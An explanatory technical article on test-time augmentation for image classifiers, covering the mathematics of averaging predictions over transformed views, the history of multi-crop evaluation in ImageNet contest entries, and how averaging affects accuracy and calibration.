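# Test-time augmentation for image classifiers and its effect on reliability

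## How averaging over transformed copies works and how its effect is measured

Test-time augmentation (TTA) is a way of getting a prediction from a trained image classifier. The user makes several altered copies of a photograph (a mirror image, a few crops, a slightly brighter version), runs the classifier on each and averages the results. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, attribute its popularity to convenience, since it works with off-the-shelf libraries, leaves the model unchanged and needs no further data. It takes more computing time, since ten copies require ten runs instead of one.

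Averaging predictions over transformed copies of an image should reduce errors caused by an unlucky framing. A crop can cut off the feature that distinguishes two species, and a network that misclassifies a picture may classify it correctly when the picture is shifted a few pixels. Experiments are needed to measure how much averaging helps in practice, but simple mathematics determines what it can and cannot do.

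### Views, policies and the average prediction

A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

One transformed copy of an input is a view, and the set of transformations that produces the views is the policy. For a policy of N transformations $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the average prediction for an image $x$ is

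$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(y \mid t_i(x)),$$

where $p(y \mid t_i(x))$ is the softmax probability of class $y$ on view $i$. Some papers call this the marginal distribution. The natural comparison is the single-pass prediction, which the model makes on the untransformed and usually centre-cropped image alone. A policy can be a fixed list, like the ten crops that ImageNet contest entrants used from 2012, or a random draw of transformations for each image. Many policies include the untransformed image as one of the views.

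In one variant of the formula, from *Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* (Kimura and Bondell, 2024), each transformation has its own weight, and a weight of zero leaves it out. Other implementations average the logits and then apply softmax, which yields the normalized geometric mean of the views' probabilities rather than the ordinary mean. The geometric mean is appealing in theory because it is the combination rule for which *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) splits a classifier's usual training loss exactly into bias, variance and diversity. The two rules give nearly the same numbers when the views roughly agree.

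TTA uses the same kinds of transformations as data augmentation during training. In training, a flipped or cropped copy comes with the correct label and is used to update the network's weights, whereas at test time there is no label and the weights stay fixed. Training on flipped images pushes a network towards invariance to flips, meaning that its prediction stays the same when an image is flipped. A perfectly invariant model gives the same output on every view, so averaging has no effect. TTA is therefore useful only when the model classifies transformed images well but gives different outputs for different views.

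Test-time adaptation, despite its similar name, is a different technique that uses unlabelled test inputs to change the model's parameters or stored statistics. The stored statistics usually belong to batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread. During training, these layers compute the mean and spread from the current batch of images. At test time, they normally use running averages stored during training. Plain test-time augmentation leaves those averages unchanged, whereas one common form of test-time adaptation recomputes them from the test images.

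### Two worked images

Suppose there are three classes, both images below belong to class A, and view 1 is the untransformed image. The last column gives the log-loss, $-\ln p(A)$, which is zero when the model gives A a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

| | A | B | C | Predicted | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, view 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | B | 0.916 |
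| Image 1, view 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 | A | 0.598 |
| Image 1, view 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A | 0.511 |
| **Image 1, average** | **0.517** | **0.333** | **0.15** | **A** | **0.660** |
| Image 2, view 1 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | A | 0.598 |
| Image 2, view 2 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | B | 1.050 |
| Image 2, view 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | B | 1.204 |
| **Image 2, average** | **0.40** | **0.55** | **0.05** | **B** | **0.916** |

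On Image 1, the single-pass prediction is wrong by a narrow margin, but two transformed views score A higher by a wider margin, so the average is a newly correct prediction. On Image 2, the single-pass prediction is right, but two transformed views score B higher and make the average a newly wrong prediction. Averaging doesn't use the label, so it can't separate the two cases. As Shanmugam and colleagues stressed in 2020, a policy that raises overall accuracy can still turn many right predictions wrong.

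### What convexity guarantees

There is nevertheless one sense in which averaging is always safe. The log-loss of the average prediction is never above the average log-loss of the views. For two views that give the true class probabilities $a$ and $b$, the claim is that

$$-\ln\frac{a+b}{2} \;\le\; \frac{-\ln a - \ln b}{2}.$$

Multiplying by −2 and taking exponentials turns this into $\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 \ge ab$, which rearranges to $(a-b)^2 \ge 0$. The inequality therefore always holds, with equality only when both views give the true class the same probability. It follows more generally from the convexity of $-\ln$, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never lies below the curve. Jensen's inequality extends the argument to any number of views. In the table, the views of Image 2 have an average log-loss of 0.951, while their average prediction has a log-loss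 of 0.916. For Image 1, the figures are 0.675 and 0.660.

The inequality only guarantees that the averaged prediction does at least as well as a randomly picked view does on average. It doesn't guarantee that TTA beats the single-pass prediction, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to use it. On Image 2, the prediction from the untransformed image has a log-loss of 0.598, well below the averaged prediction's 0.916. If the transformed views are worse than the original, including them in the average can increase the log-loss.

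*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (Kimura, 2024; first released in 2021) proves the corresponding result for squared error. The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the views minus their "ambiguity", which is the mean squared distance of the views from their own average. For the probability of A on Image 2, the views have a mean squared error of 0.372 and an ambiguity of 0.012, so the average has a squared error of 0.360. The squared error for the untransformed image is 0.203. Disagreement between the views therefore reduces the error by 0.012 here, far less than the 0.169 that transforming the image adds.

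Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, show that for convex losses the expected loss of an averaged prediction never rises as more predictions are added, provided the predictions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Views drawn at random from one policy meet this condition, but an untransformed image followed by a series of crops does not, because there is good reason to expect the untransformed image to be the better input. Duplicates can also break the result. If a third prediction repeats the first of two independent ones, the expected loss of the average rises or stays the same, because the first prediction now counts twice. A policy with several nearly identical crops carries the same risk.

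None of this applies to accuracy, because the classification error (0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one) is not convex. Mattei and Garreau illustrate the difference with a small network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. They produced the predictions with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, rather than by transforming images, but averaged them in the same way. As they averaged more predictions, the log-loss fell steadily, while accuracy over the whole test set followed no clear pattern.

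### Correlated views and shared errors

The average of ten independent measurements has a tenth of the variance of a single measurement. Kimura derives an equivalent result for TTA. If the errors of N views have mean zero and are uncorrelated, the squared error of the average prediction is 1/N of the views' mean squared error. He notes that this does not describe real TTA, because every view passes through the same network and he therefore expects the errors to be very highly correlated.

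The effect of correlation is easy to work out. Let $s^2$ be the variance of one view's error across images, and let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two views. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, here N terms of size $s^2$ and N(N − 1) terms of size $r s^2$. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

With r = 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, averaging ten views removes 18 percent of the variance. The table lists the share removed for other values.

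| Correlation r | 2 views | 5 views | 10 views | 30 views | Unlimited views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 90% | 96.7% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 45% | 48.3% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 16% | 18% | 19.3% | 20% |

At r = 0.8, the first extra view achieves half of the maximum gain from averaging, and going from ten views to thirty triples the computation for another 1.3 percentage points. For strongly convex losses, the improvement that Mattei and Garreau can guarantee from the N-th prediction diminishes in the same way, in proportion to (1 − r)/(N(N − 1)).

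The floor at r comes from error that all views of an image share. The error of view $i$ can be written as $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all views of the image and $e_i$ is specific to one view. The mean error is then $b$ plus the mean of the $e_i$. Adding views shrinks the mean of the $e_i$ towards zero but does not change $b$. In this simple model, r is the share of the variance that comes from $b$. An error that is the same on every image has no variance, so it does not appear in the formula, but averaging does not remove it either. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) gives the classical version of this split, in which squared error consists of a bias term, a variance term scaled by 1/N and a covariance term scaled by (1 − 1/N). Only the variance term vanishes as N grows.

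Transformed copies of an image often share errors. If the training data mislabelled one breed of dog as another, the network makes the same mistake on the mirror image and on every crop. If fog covers a photograph, it covers all the crops as well, and the stored batch normalization statistics, which come from clear images, fit none of them. Averaging cannot correct an error when a wrong class has a higher probability than the correct class on every view, because the wrong class then also has a higher probability in the average, regardless of the number of views or their weights.

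*RiSE* (2026), a paper on finding forged regions in images of text, shows that the average over independent random views of one image converges to the expected prediction under the augmentation policy. With $N$ views, the typical gap between the two is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many views. This agrees with the formula for correlated errors, because for one fixed image $b$ is constant and only the $e_i$ vary. Adding views makes the average more stable, but the expected prediction can still be wrong.

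Mattei and Garreau prove that, under some regularity conditions, once enough predictions have been averaged, each additional one lowers the expected classification error if the limiting average is correct, and raises it if the limiting average gives the true class the lowest score. Majority voting between two classes works similarly. If each of three independent votes is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, but if each is right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 35.2 percent of the time. Averaging can therefore reduce accuracy on images that the model tends to get wrong, because it removes the correct predictions that a single pass sometimes makes by chance.

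### Accurate views against varied views

A useful policy therefore needs views that the classifier labels accurately but with different errors. These goals conflict because drastic transformations add variety but lead to more mistakes, while gentle ones preserve the original accuracy and add almost no new information.

In *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026) work out when adding one transformed copy helps a two-class classifier. They code each prediction as +1 or −1, average the two and measure a scaled squared loss. The change in loss is then an accuracy gap minus a diversity gain. Adding the copy lowers the loss when the percentage of images on which the two predictions disagree is more than twice the accuracy gap in percentage points. If the original is right on 80 percent of images and the copy on 76 percent, they have to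 disagree on more than 8 percent.

This rule depends on how a tie is scored. When the two predictions disagree, their average is zero, which the squared loss counts as a quarter of an error. A user who has to name a class would toss a coin and be wrong half the time. With that scoring, the diversity gain disappears and the error rate is the mean of the two error rates. When two views disagree, averaging their probabilities picks the class favored by the more confident view, so it does better than a coin toss only if the more confident view is right more often than the less confident one. The two worked images fit this account. On Image 1 the wrong view favored B by only 0.05, and on Image 2 the wrong views were the confident ones.

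A transformation's performance alone is a poor guide to its value in a policy. Kimura and Bondell trained a small network on 50 handwritten digits from MNIST, in ten trials, and tested combinations of transformations. Without TTA, the network reached 62.1 percent accuracy. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees in either direction cut accuracy to about 47 percent, and averaging the original with one rotation gave about 60 percent. Averaging the original with both rotations gave 62.5 percent, and adding a noisy copy raised this to 63.6 percent, the best result of any combination. The two rotations plausibly cause opposite errors that partly cancel. The evidence is weak, however, because the best combination gained only 1.5 percentage points, while results varied between trials with standard deviations of two to five points. A network trained on 50 digits also has far more to gain than a modern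 one.

High correlation between the views' errors also makes it hard to tell which views matter. Kimura derives a formula for the best weights, but it requires inverting the matrix of error correlations, which he notes is typically singular or nearly so when the errors are almost the same. He also simulated error correlations with random numbers and counted how often dropping one transformation did not raise the error. This happened in about 38 percent of trials at a correlation of 0.33 and in about 49 percent at 0.99.

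### Accuracy, calibration and likelihood

The most direct measure of TTA's effect is the change in accuracy, which equals the newly correct predictions minus the newly wrong ones, divided by the number of images. If averaging corrects 30 predictions in a thousand and makes 18 correct ones wrong, accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points, but this net figure doesn't show the 18 new errors. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at matched computation, which for TTA means testing whether a larger model run once would have done as well as a smaller one run N times.

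Accuracy ignores the probabilities themselves, which matter whenever somebody acts on a model's confidence. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right: among predictions made with 80 percent confidence, a calibrated model gets 80 percent right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n test predictions into M bins by confidence and takes the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of each bin:

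$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, while the other 400 have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.65. If each group has its own bin, both gaps are 0.05, so the ECE is 0.05. If all 1,000 share one bin, mean confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.80. The ECE then drops to 0.01, although the model has not changed, because overconfidence in the first group cancels underconfidence in the second.

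*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) lists further problems with ECE. ECE is a biased estimate of the true miscalibration, and the bias can differ between models, which undermines comparisons. It also depends only on the top class's probability and not on the others. Finally, a useless model can get a perfect score. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class 10 percent on every image has 10 percent confidence, 10 percent accuracy and an ECE of zero. This matters for TTA in particular because averaging tends to lower confidence, which can raise or lower ECE depending on whether the model was already overconfident.

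Log-likelihood avoids several of these problems. It is the mean of $\ln p(y_i \mid x_i)$ over the test images, where $y_i$ is the true class of image $x_i$. This is the mean log-loss with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Log-likelihood needs no bins, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Uninformative predictions therefore score worse, as do overconfident ones. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, is also a proper scoring rule.

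The weakness of log-likelihood is that it depends on the overall scale of a model's confidence, which is easy to correct afterwards. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all the logits by one number T, fitted on held-out data, before the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so at T = 2 the prediction (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) becomes about (0.46, 0.40, 0.14). The order of the classes stays the same, so temperature scaling does not change accuracy when there is one prediction per image. With several views, rescaling the average prediction also preserves the winning class, but rescaling each view before averaging changes how much the confident views count and can change the winner.

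Ashukha and colleagues found that the ranking of methods by log-likelihood can change with the temperature, most noticeably with augmentation on ImageNet. They therefore proposed the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood after temperature scaling. To compute it without a separate validation set, they split the test set randomly into halves, fit the temperature on one half, score the other, swap the two, and average over five splits. The measure reflects accuracy as well as uncertainty. It correlated with accuracy at above 0.95 in their 2020 experiments, so a method that raises accuracy will usually raise the calibrated log-likelihood too.

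Gillis and Trappenberg's survey describes two later findings that limit how widely these measures apply. Newer networks are often better calibrated without correction than the older ones that prompted much of this research, so TTA may not improve a current network's calibration even if it improved that of a 2016 network. Temperature scaling corrects confidence only on images like those used to set the temperature, so a network whose confidence is accurate on clear photographs can still be confidently wrong on foggy ones.

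## Ten crops per image: the ImageNet contest entries, 2012 to 2015

TTA became routine in image classification through the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, an annual contest in which teams trained classifiers on about 1.2 million photographs from 1,000 classes. The organizers ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct class is not among the model's five most probable classes. Papers usually also report top-1 error, the share of images for which the most probable class is wrong. Computing time did not affect the ranking, so a team could run its network a hundred times on each image without penalty.

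### AlexNet's ten patches

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 contest with AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. To classify a photograph, they rescaled it so that its shorter side measured 256 pixels and cut out the central 256 by 256 square. They took five patches of 224 by 224 pixels from this square, one at each corner and one in the centre, and added the mirror image of each. They ran the network on all ten patches and averaged the softmax outputs.

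Ten-crop averaging suited the network, which had been trained on random 224-pixel patches of 256-pixel squares and on the patches' mirror images. Neighbouring corner patches share 86 percent of their pixels, and diagonally opposite ones share 73 percent, so their errors should be highly correlated and the gain from averaging modest. On the test images of the 2010 contest, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that averaging reduced the top-1 error from 39.0 to 37.5 percent and the top-5 error from 18.3 to 17.0 percent, while requiring ten times the computation.

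### Ninety views, then 144

*Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification* (Howard, 2013) describes Howard's entry in the 2013 contest. He estimated that AlexNet's central square leaves out roughly 30 percent of a typical photograph's pixels. He took three squares from each picture (left, centre and right, or top, centre and bottom), rescaled each to three sizes and applied AlexNet's ten crops to each result, which gave 90 views. Using all 90 instead of the original ten lowered the top-1 error of his retrained AlexNet from 39.1 to 37.1 percent. The extra squares alone lowered it by 1.4 percentage points and the extra sizes alone by 0.8. The squares probably helped more because they contain parts of the photograph that the central one lacks.

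Ninety passes per image were too slow for many applications, so Howard reduced the number with a greedy search. It starts with the best single view and keeps adding another until the average prediction stops improving. Ten views chosen this way had an error of 37.2 percent, nearly as good as all 90, with the same number of passes as AlexNet originally used. Fifteen views matched the full set. Howard preferred this search to learning a weight for each view because the views' predictions were almost collinear, which tends to produce large weights of opposite sign. Kimura's formula for the best weights has the same problem. Howard did not report the error for a single view. He also did not describe using separate images to choose the views, so the errors of the greedy sets may be slightly lower than they would be on new photographs.

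GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, won the 2014 contest with still more crops. Its developers rescaled each photograph to four sizes, with shorter sides of 256, 288, 320 and 352 pixels, and took three squares from each. Every square gave six crops: the four corners, the centre and the whole square shrunk to 224 pixels. With mirror images, this made 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 views. The team averaged the softmax outputs of seven networks over all 144 views, so the winning entry needed 1,008 forward passes per image. Taking the maximum over crops worked less well than averaging.

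*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), the GoogLeNet paper, reports the effect of extra crops separately from that of extra networks. One network had a top-5 error of 10.07 percent with one crop, 9.15 percent with ten and 7.89 percent with 144. Seven networks combined had errors of 8.09, 7.62 and 6.67 percent with the same numbers of crops. Seven networks with one crop each therefore had a lower error than one network with ten crops. They also needed only seven passes per image instead of ten, although the team had to train all seven networks. They probably did better because separately trained networks make more varied mistakes than one network makes on overlapping crops.

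The first nine additional crops lowered the single network's error by 0.92 points, and the next 134 lowered it by another 1.26. If all the crops were equally correlated, the variance formula would suggest that ten crops achieve about nine tenths of the gain from 144, but they achieved only 42 percent. The comparison is rough because error rates need not follow that formula, but the larger set does include new sizes and new parts of the photograph, which should make its views less alike. The GoogLeNet team nevertheless wrote that such aggressive cropping may be unnecessary in real applications, because the benefit of further crops becomes marginal.

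### Dense evaluation in VGG and ResNet

Overlapping crops waste computation because the network processes the shared pixels repeatedly. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used a method that needs less computation for their VGG networks, which came second in 2014. They converted the final fully connected layers into convolutions so that the network could take an image of any size. One pass over the whole image then gives class scores at each position, and averaging them over all positions gives the prediction. They called this dense evaluation, and they also averaged the scores for the original and mirrored images.

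To compare dense evaluation with cropping, Simonyan and Zisserman tested the same networks on 150 crops per image, taken from a five-by-five grid, with mirrored copies, at each of three sizes. Their 19-layer network had a top-1 error of 24.8 percent with dense evaluation at three sizes and 24.6 percent with the crops. Averaging both sets of predictions gave 24.4 percent. They suggested that the methods complement each other because crops are padded with zeros at their borders, while dense evaluation uses the neighbouring part of the photograph.

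Simonyan and Zisserman doubted that the small gain from using 150 crops justified the extra time. For a square photograph, their six dense passes cover about as many pixels as 19 crops, so dense evaluation took roughly an eighth of the computation. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of the 150-crop result.

ResNet, the 2015 winner, used both approaches. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) compares network designs using "standard 10-crop testing". Its best scores come from dense evaluation averaged over five image sizes, with shorter sides from 224 to 640 pixels. This lowered the top-1 error of the 152-layer network from 21.43 to 19.38 percent. For a square photograph, the five sizes contain as many pixels as 18 crops, so dense evaluation took more computation than 10-crop testing.

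The table gives top-5 errors for single networks. AlexNet's figures are for the 2010 test images, and the others are for the 2012 validation set.

| Network | Cheaper evaluation | Top-5 error | Costlier evaluation | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 pass | 18.3% | 10 passes | 17.0% |
| Howard's network | 10 passes | 17.4% | 90 passes | 15.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 1 pass | 10.07% | 144 passes | 7.89% |
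| VGG, 19 layers | 6 dense passes | 7.5% | 150 passes | 7.4% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 10 passes | 5.71% | dense, 5 sizes | 4.49% |

### Scores that are hard to compare

Because each team chose its own evaluation method, a difference between two published error rates could come from the networks or from the crops. Simonyan and Zisserman reported a top-1 error of 24.4 percent for their 16-layer network, VGG-16, combining crops with dense evaluation. When the ResNet team tested VGG-16 with ten crops, they got 28.07 percent. That gap of about 3.7 points is larger than the gap of about three points between the ResNet team's own 34-layer and 152-layer networks.

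*Dilated Residual Networks* (2017) reports a top-1 error for an ordinary 18-layer ResNet of 30.43 percent on the centre crop and 28.22 percent with ten crops. The paper's redesigned version of that network had an error of 28.00 percent on the centre crop, 2.43 points lower than the original. A reader who compared this with the original's ten-crop score would see almost no improvement.

The measured benefit of a new design can depend on the number of crops, even when both networks are evaluated the same way. *Kervolutional Neural Networks* (2019) replaces ordinary convolutions with a nonlinear version. In a 50-layer ResNet, this lowered top-1 error by 0.29 points with one crop and 0.80 points with ten. In an 18-layer ResNet, the reductions were 0.50 and 0.45 points, so using ten crops doesn't consistently increase the measured benefit.

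In other papers, the single-crop and multi-crop results differ in more than the number of crops. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reports single-crop errors on a validation set that excludes blacklisted images, but multi-crop errors on all 50,000 images, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate the effect of cropping. The main results table of *Wider or Deeper* (2016) lists single-crop scores at several crop sizes alongside a ten-crop score for VGG-16.

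*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), a follow-up from the ResNet team, reports that the 152-layer network's error fell from 23.0 percent on one 224-pixel crop to 21.3 percent on one 320-pixel crop. Ten smaller crops gave about the same error, 21.43 percent, but took about five times as much computation, because the larger crop has only twice as many pixels as one small crop.

The team called the 224-pixel test "negatively biased". They had trained the network on photographs whose shorter side varied from 256 to 480 pixels, but tested it at 256, the scale at which objects look smallest. A 320-pixel crop from a 320-pixel image makes objects larger and includes the edges that a 224-pixel centre crop leaves out. The ten crops also include the edges, but they don't make objects larger.

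### The effect of apparent object size

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, worked out how much the usual procedures change the size of objects. In training, software typically selects a random region covering between 8 and 100 percent of the photograph and rescales it to 224 pixels. This enlarges whatever is inside. At test time, it shrinks the whole photograph to about 256 pixels and crops the centre. For a square image, the ratio of an object's size in testing to its size in training is

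$$\frac{\sigma L}{c},$$

where $\sigma$ is the side of the training region as a fraction of the photograph's side, $L$ is the side of the test image before cropping, and $c$ is the side of the training crop. The average value of $\sigma$ is about 0.71, and 256/224 is 1.14, so objects appear on average at about 0.8 times their training size. In the most extreme case they appear at a third of it. Convolutional networks have no built-in tolerance for changes of scale, so this mismatch can cause errors.

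A larger test image reduces the mismatch. Touvron and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on 224-pixel crops and tested it on one crop per image at several resolutions:

| Test crop (pixels) | 128 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 78.4% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |

Accuracy peaked at 288 pixels, 1.4 points above the score at the training resolution. It fell at higher resolutions, partly because larger inputs change the statistics of the signals that reach the final layers. After the researchers briefly retrained the last normalization layer and the classifier at 384 pixels, accuracy at that resolution reached 79.0 percent.

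The improvement with larger test images is more plausibly explained by a better match in object size between training and test images than by finer detail. Touvron and colleagues found that models tested at 224 pixels did better when trained at 160 pixels than at 224, although the test images were equally detailed in both cases.

Multi-scale policies such as GoogLeNet's therefore probably help partly because some of the views show objects closer to their training size. A single pass at a better resolution would give that part of the benefit with much less computation. AlexNet's ten crops all have the same scale, so their gain must come from something else.

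Averaging over sizes still helps when there is no mismatch between training and testing to correct. Simonyan and Zisserman trained some of their networks on crops from images with a fixed shorter side of 256 pixels. Testing at 224, 256 and 288 pixels instead of 256 alone lowered the top-1 error of the 16-layer and 19-layer networks by 0.4 percentage points each. After Touvron and colleagues had adjusted their 50-layer ResNet to the higher resolution, averaging its predictions at 352 and 384 pixels raised accuracy from 79.0 to 79.5 percent.

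Ten crops added less in the paper's test of PNASNet-5-Large, a bigger network. Raising the resolution from 331 to 480 pixels and retraining the last layers improved its accuracy from 82.7 to 83.7 percent, and ten crops then raised it to 83.9 percent. On 50,000 validation images, ten crops therefore added a net total of about 100 correct answers for ten times the computation. This is only one network, and the paper gives no ten-crop score for it at the original resolution, so it isn't clear how much the resolution change and retraining had reduced the usual gain from ten crops.

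### Single crops as the default

By around 2020, published scores were commonly based on one centre crop. Touvron and colleagues' paper compares leading ImageNet models using only single-crop results. *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* (2020) follows the usual method of resizing the image to the target resolution divided by 0.875 and cropping the centre. For a 224-pixel crop, the image is resized to 256 pixels, the same size AlexNet used.

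In 2025, PyTorch's image library, torchvision, still listed single-crop accuracy for its pretrained ImageNet classifiers, although it also supplied a ten-crop transformation. Bai, Shu and colleagues' 2026 study likewise compares predictions using an additional view against a single-pass baseline.

Multi-crop evaluation remains useful when training time matters more than testing time. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes an attempt to reach 94 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with as little training as possible. One of its methods averages the classifier's outputs for six views of each test image: the original, two copies shifted diagonally by one pixel in opposite directions, and the mirror images of all three. The original and its mirror image are weighted 0.25 each, and the other four views 0.125 each. Averaging raises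 accuracy, so training can stop sooner. With this method, training reached the target in 4.2 seconds on an A100 processor. Using more crops raised accuracy further but added more testing time than it could save in training.

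## Accuracy against calibration: the 2020 ImageNet ensemble study

The ImageNet contests scored teams only on which classes their networks ranked highest, so the results don't show how averaging over crops affects the probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues measured this in 2020, when they compared methods for combining several predictions into one. Their reference method was the deep ensemble, which trains several networks independently from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. On ImageNet, TTA made deep ensembles more accurate but lowered their log-likelihood. After temperature scaling, the ensembles with TTA had higher log-likelihood than those without it.

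### Measuring a method in networks

The study ranks methods by calibrated log-likelihood because anyone who needs good probabilities can easily fit a temperature. Comparing raw log-likelihoods partly measures an error that this step would remove. On CIFAR-10, for example, several Bayesian methods, which average over random variations of one network's weights, scored better than an ordinary network before temperature scaling, but most of that advantage disappeared afterwards. In separate work, Ashukha and colleagues also used calibrated log-likelihood as the objective when searching for TTA policies.

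Differences in log-likelihood are hard to interpret, so the study converts them into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent (DEE) of a method that averages k predictions is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

$$\mathrm{DEE}(k) = \min\{\, l \ge 1 : \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{deep ensemble}}(l) \ge \mathrm{CLL}_{\text{method}}(k) \,\}.$$

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, averaged over repeated runs. Linear interpolation between whole ensemble sizes allows fractional values.

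Most methods scored poorly on this scale. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 50 predictions per image, snapshot ensembles, which save one network's weights at several points during training, had a DEE of 4.2. Fast geometric ensembling, a similar method with shorter training cycles, had a DEE of 1.5. Variational inference, one of the Bayesian methods, had a DEE of only 1.2, so 50 forward passes with it performed little better than one pass through an ordinary network.

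### One random view per network

An ensemble needs one forward pass per member, so Ashukha and colleagues could add test-time augmentation without extra passes by giving each member its own random view of the image instead of the same centre crop. On ImageNet, the views were random resized crops and horizontal flips, which they had also used in training. They also ran a single network on several random views, which takes as many passes as an ensemble but requires training only one network.

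The table shows the ResNet-50 results. Calibrated log-loss is the calibrated log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so lower is better. A single network tested on the centre crop had an error of 23.86 percent and a calibrated log-loss of 0.938.

| Measure | Passes | Deep ensemble, centre crop | Deep ensemble, random views | One network, random views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 error | 10 | 20.90% | 20.16% | 21.60% |
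| Top-1 error | 50 | 20.63% | 19.39% | 21.06% |
| Calibrated log-loss | 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| Calibrated log-loss | 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.851 |
| Calibrated log-loss | 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.805 |

With 50 passes, one network on random views came within 0.43 percentage points of the error of 50 networks on the centre crop. It also beat an ensemble of 50 snapshots on the centre crop, which had an error of 21.48 percent and a calibrated log-loss of 0.830. The study describes a single network with TTA as performing close to a deep ensemble of the same size, but this is more accurate for its error than for its probabilities. The single network's calibrated log-loss of 0.805 equals that of a ten-network ensemble, so its 50 views have a DEE of about 10. With five passes, the single network was well behind the five-network ensemble.

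Random views also help only when the ensemble is large enough. They raised the calibrated log-loss of the five-network ensemble from 0.823 to 0.855, but lowered it slightly for ten networks and clearly for 50. A random resized crop can cover as little as 8 percent of a photograph, so a single one is usually a worse input than the centre crop. Averaging five predictions is apparently not enough to make up for this.

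Bayesian methods improved a lot with random views, but only matched an ordinary network that also used them. With 50 views, the two Bayesian methods, variational inference and the K-FAC Laplace approximation, had calibrated log-losses of 0.805 and 0.809, and the ordinary network had 0.805.

On the CIFAR datasets, strong ensembles gained little and sometimes got worse. With an ensemble of 100 ResNet-110 networks, random views lowered the error on CIFAR-100 from 16.97 to 16.74 percent. With 100 VGG-16 networks, random views raised the error from 19.88 to 20.23 percent and the calibrated log-loss from 0.723 to 0.731. Single networks still benefited, with 100 views lowering the error of one ResNet-110 from 22.66 to 20.98 percent.

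Ashukha and colleagues suggest that small images limit the variety of views. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and the random crops shift them by at most four pixels. Object size may also matter. Touvron and colleagues described how centre crops show objects at different sizes than in training. Random resized crops restore the training sizes, which may explain part of the ImageNet gain. CIFAR crops do not change the scale, so this mismatch does not arise.

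### Why averaging lowers confidence

The log-likelihood of the deep ensembles fell because averaging made them underconfident. Let $\hat y$ be the class with the highest average probability. The confidence of the average prediction is then

$$\bar p(\hat y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(\hat y \mid t_i(x)) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_y p(y \mid t_i(x)).$$

Each term on the left is the probability of $\hat y$ on one view, which cannot exceed that view's highest probability. The two sides are equal only if $\hat y$ is a top class on every view. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) derives the same inequality for ensembles of networks. It also applies to views because it depends only on the predictions.

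The inequality compares the averaged prediction's confidence with the mean confidence of the views, not with the confidence of the single-pass prediction. In the first worked image, averaging raised confidence from 0.45 on the untransformed image to 0.517, still below the three views' mean of 0.533.

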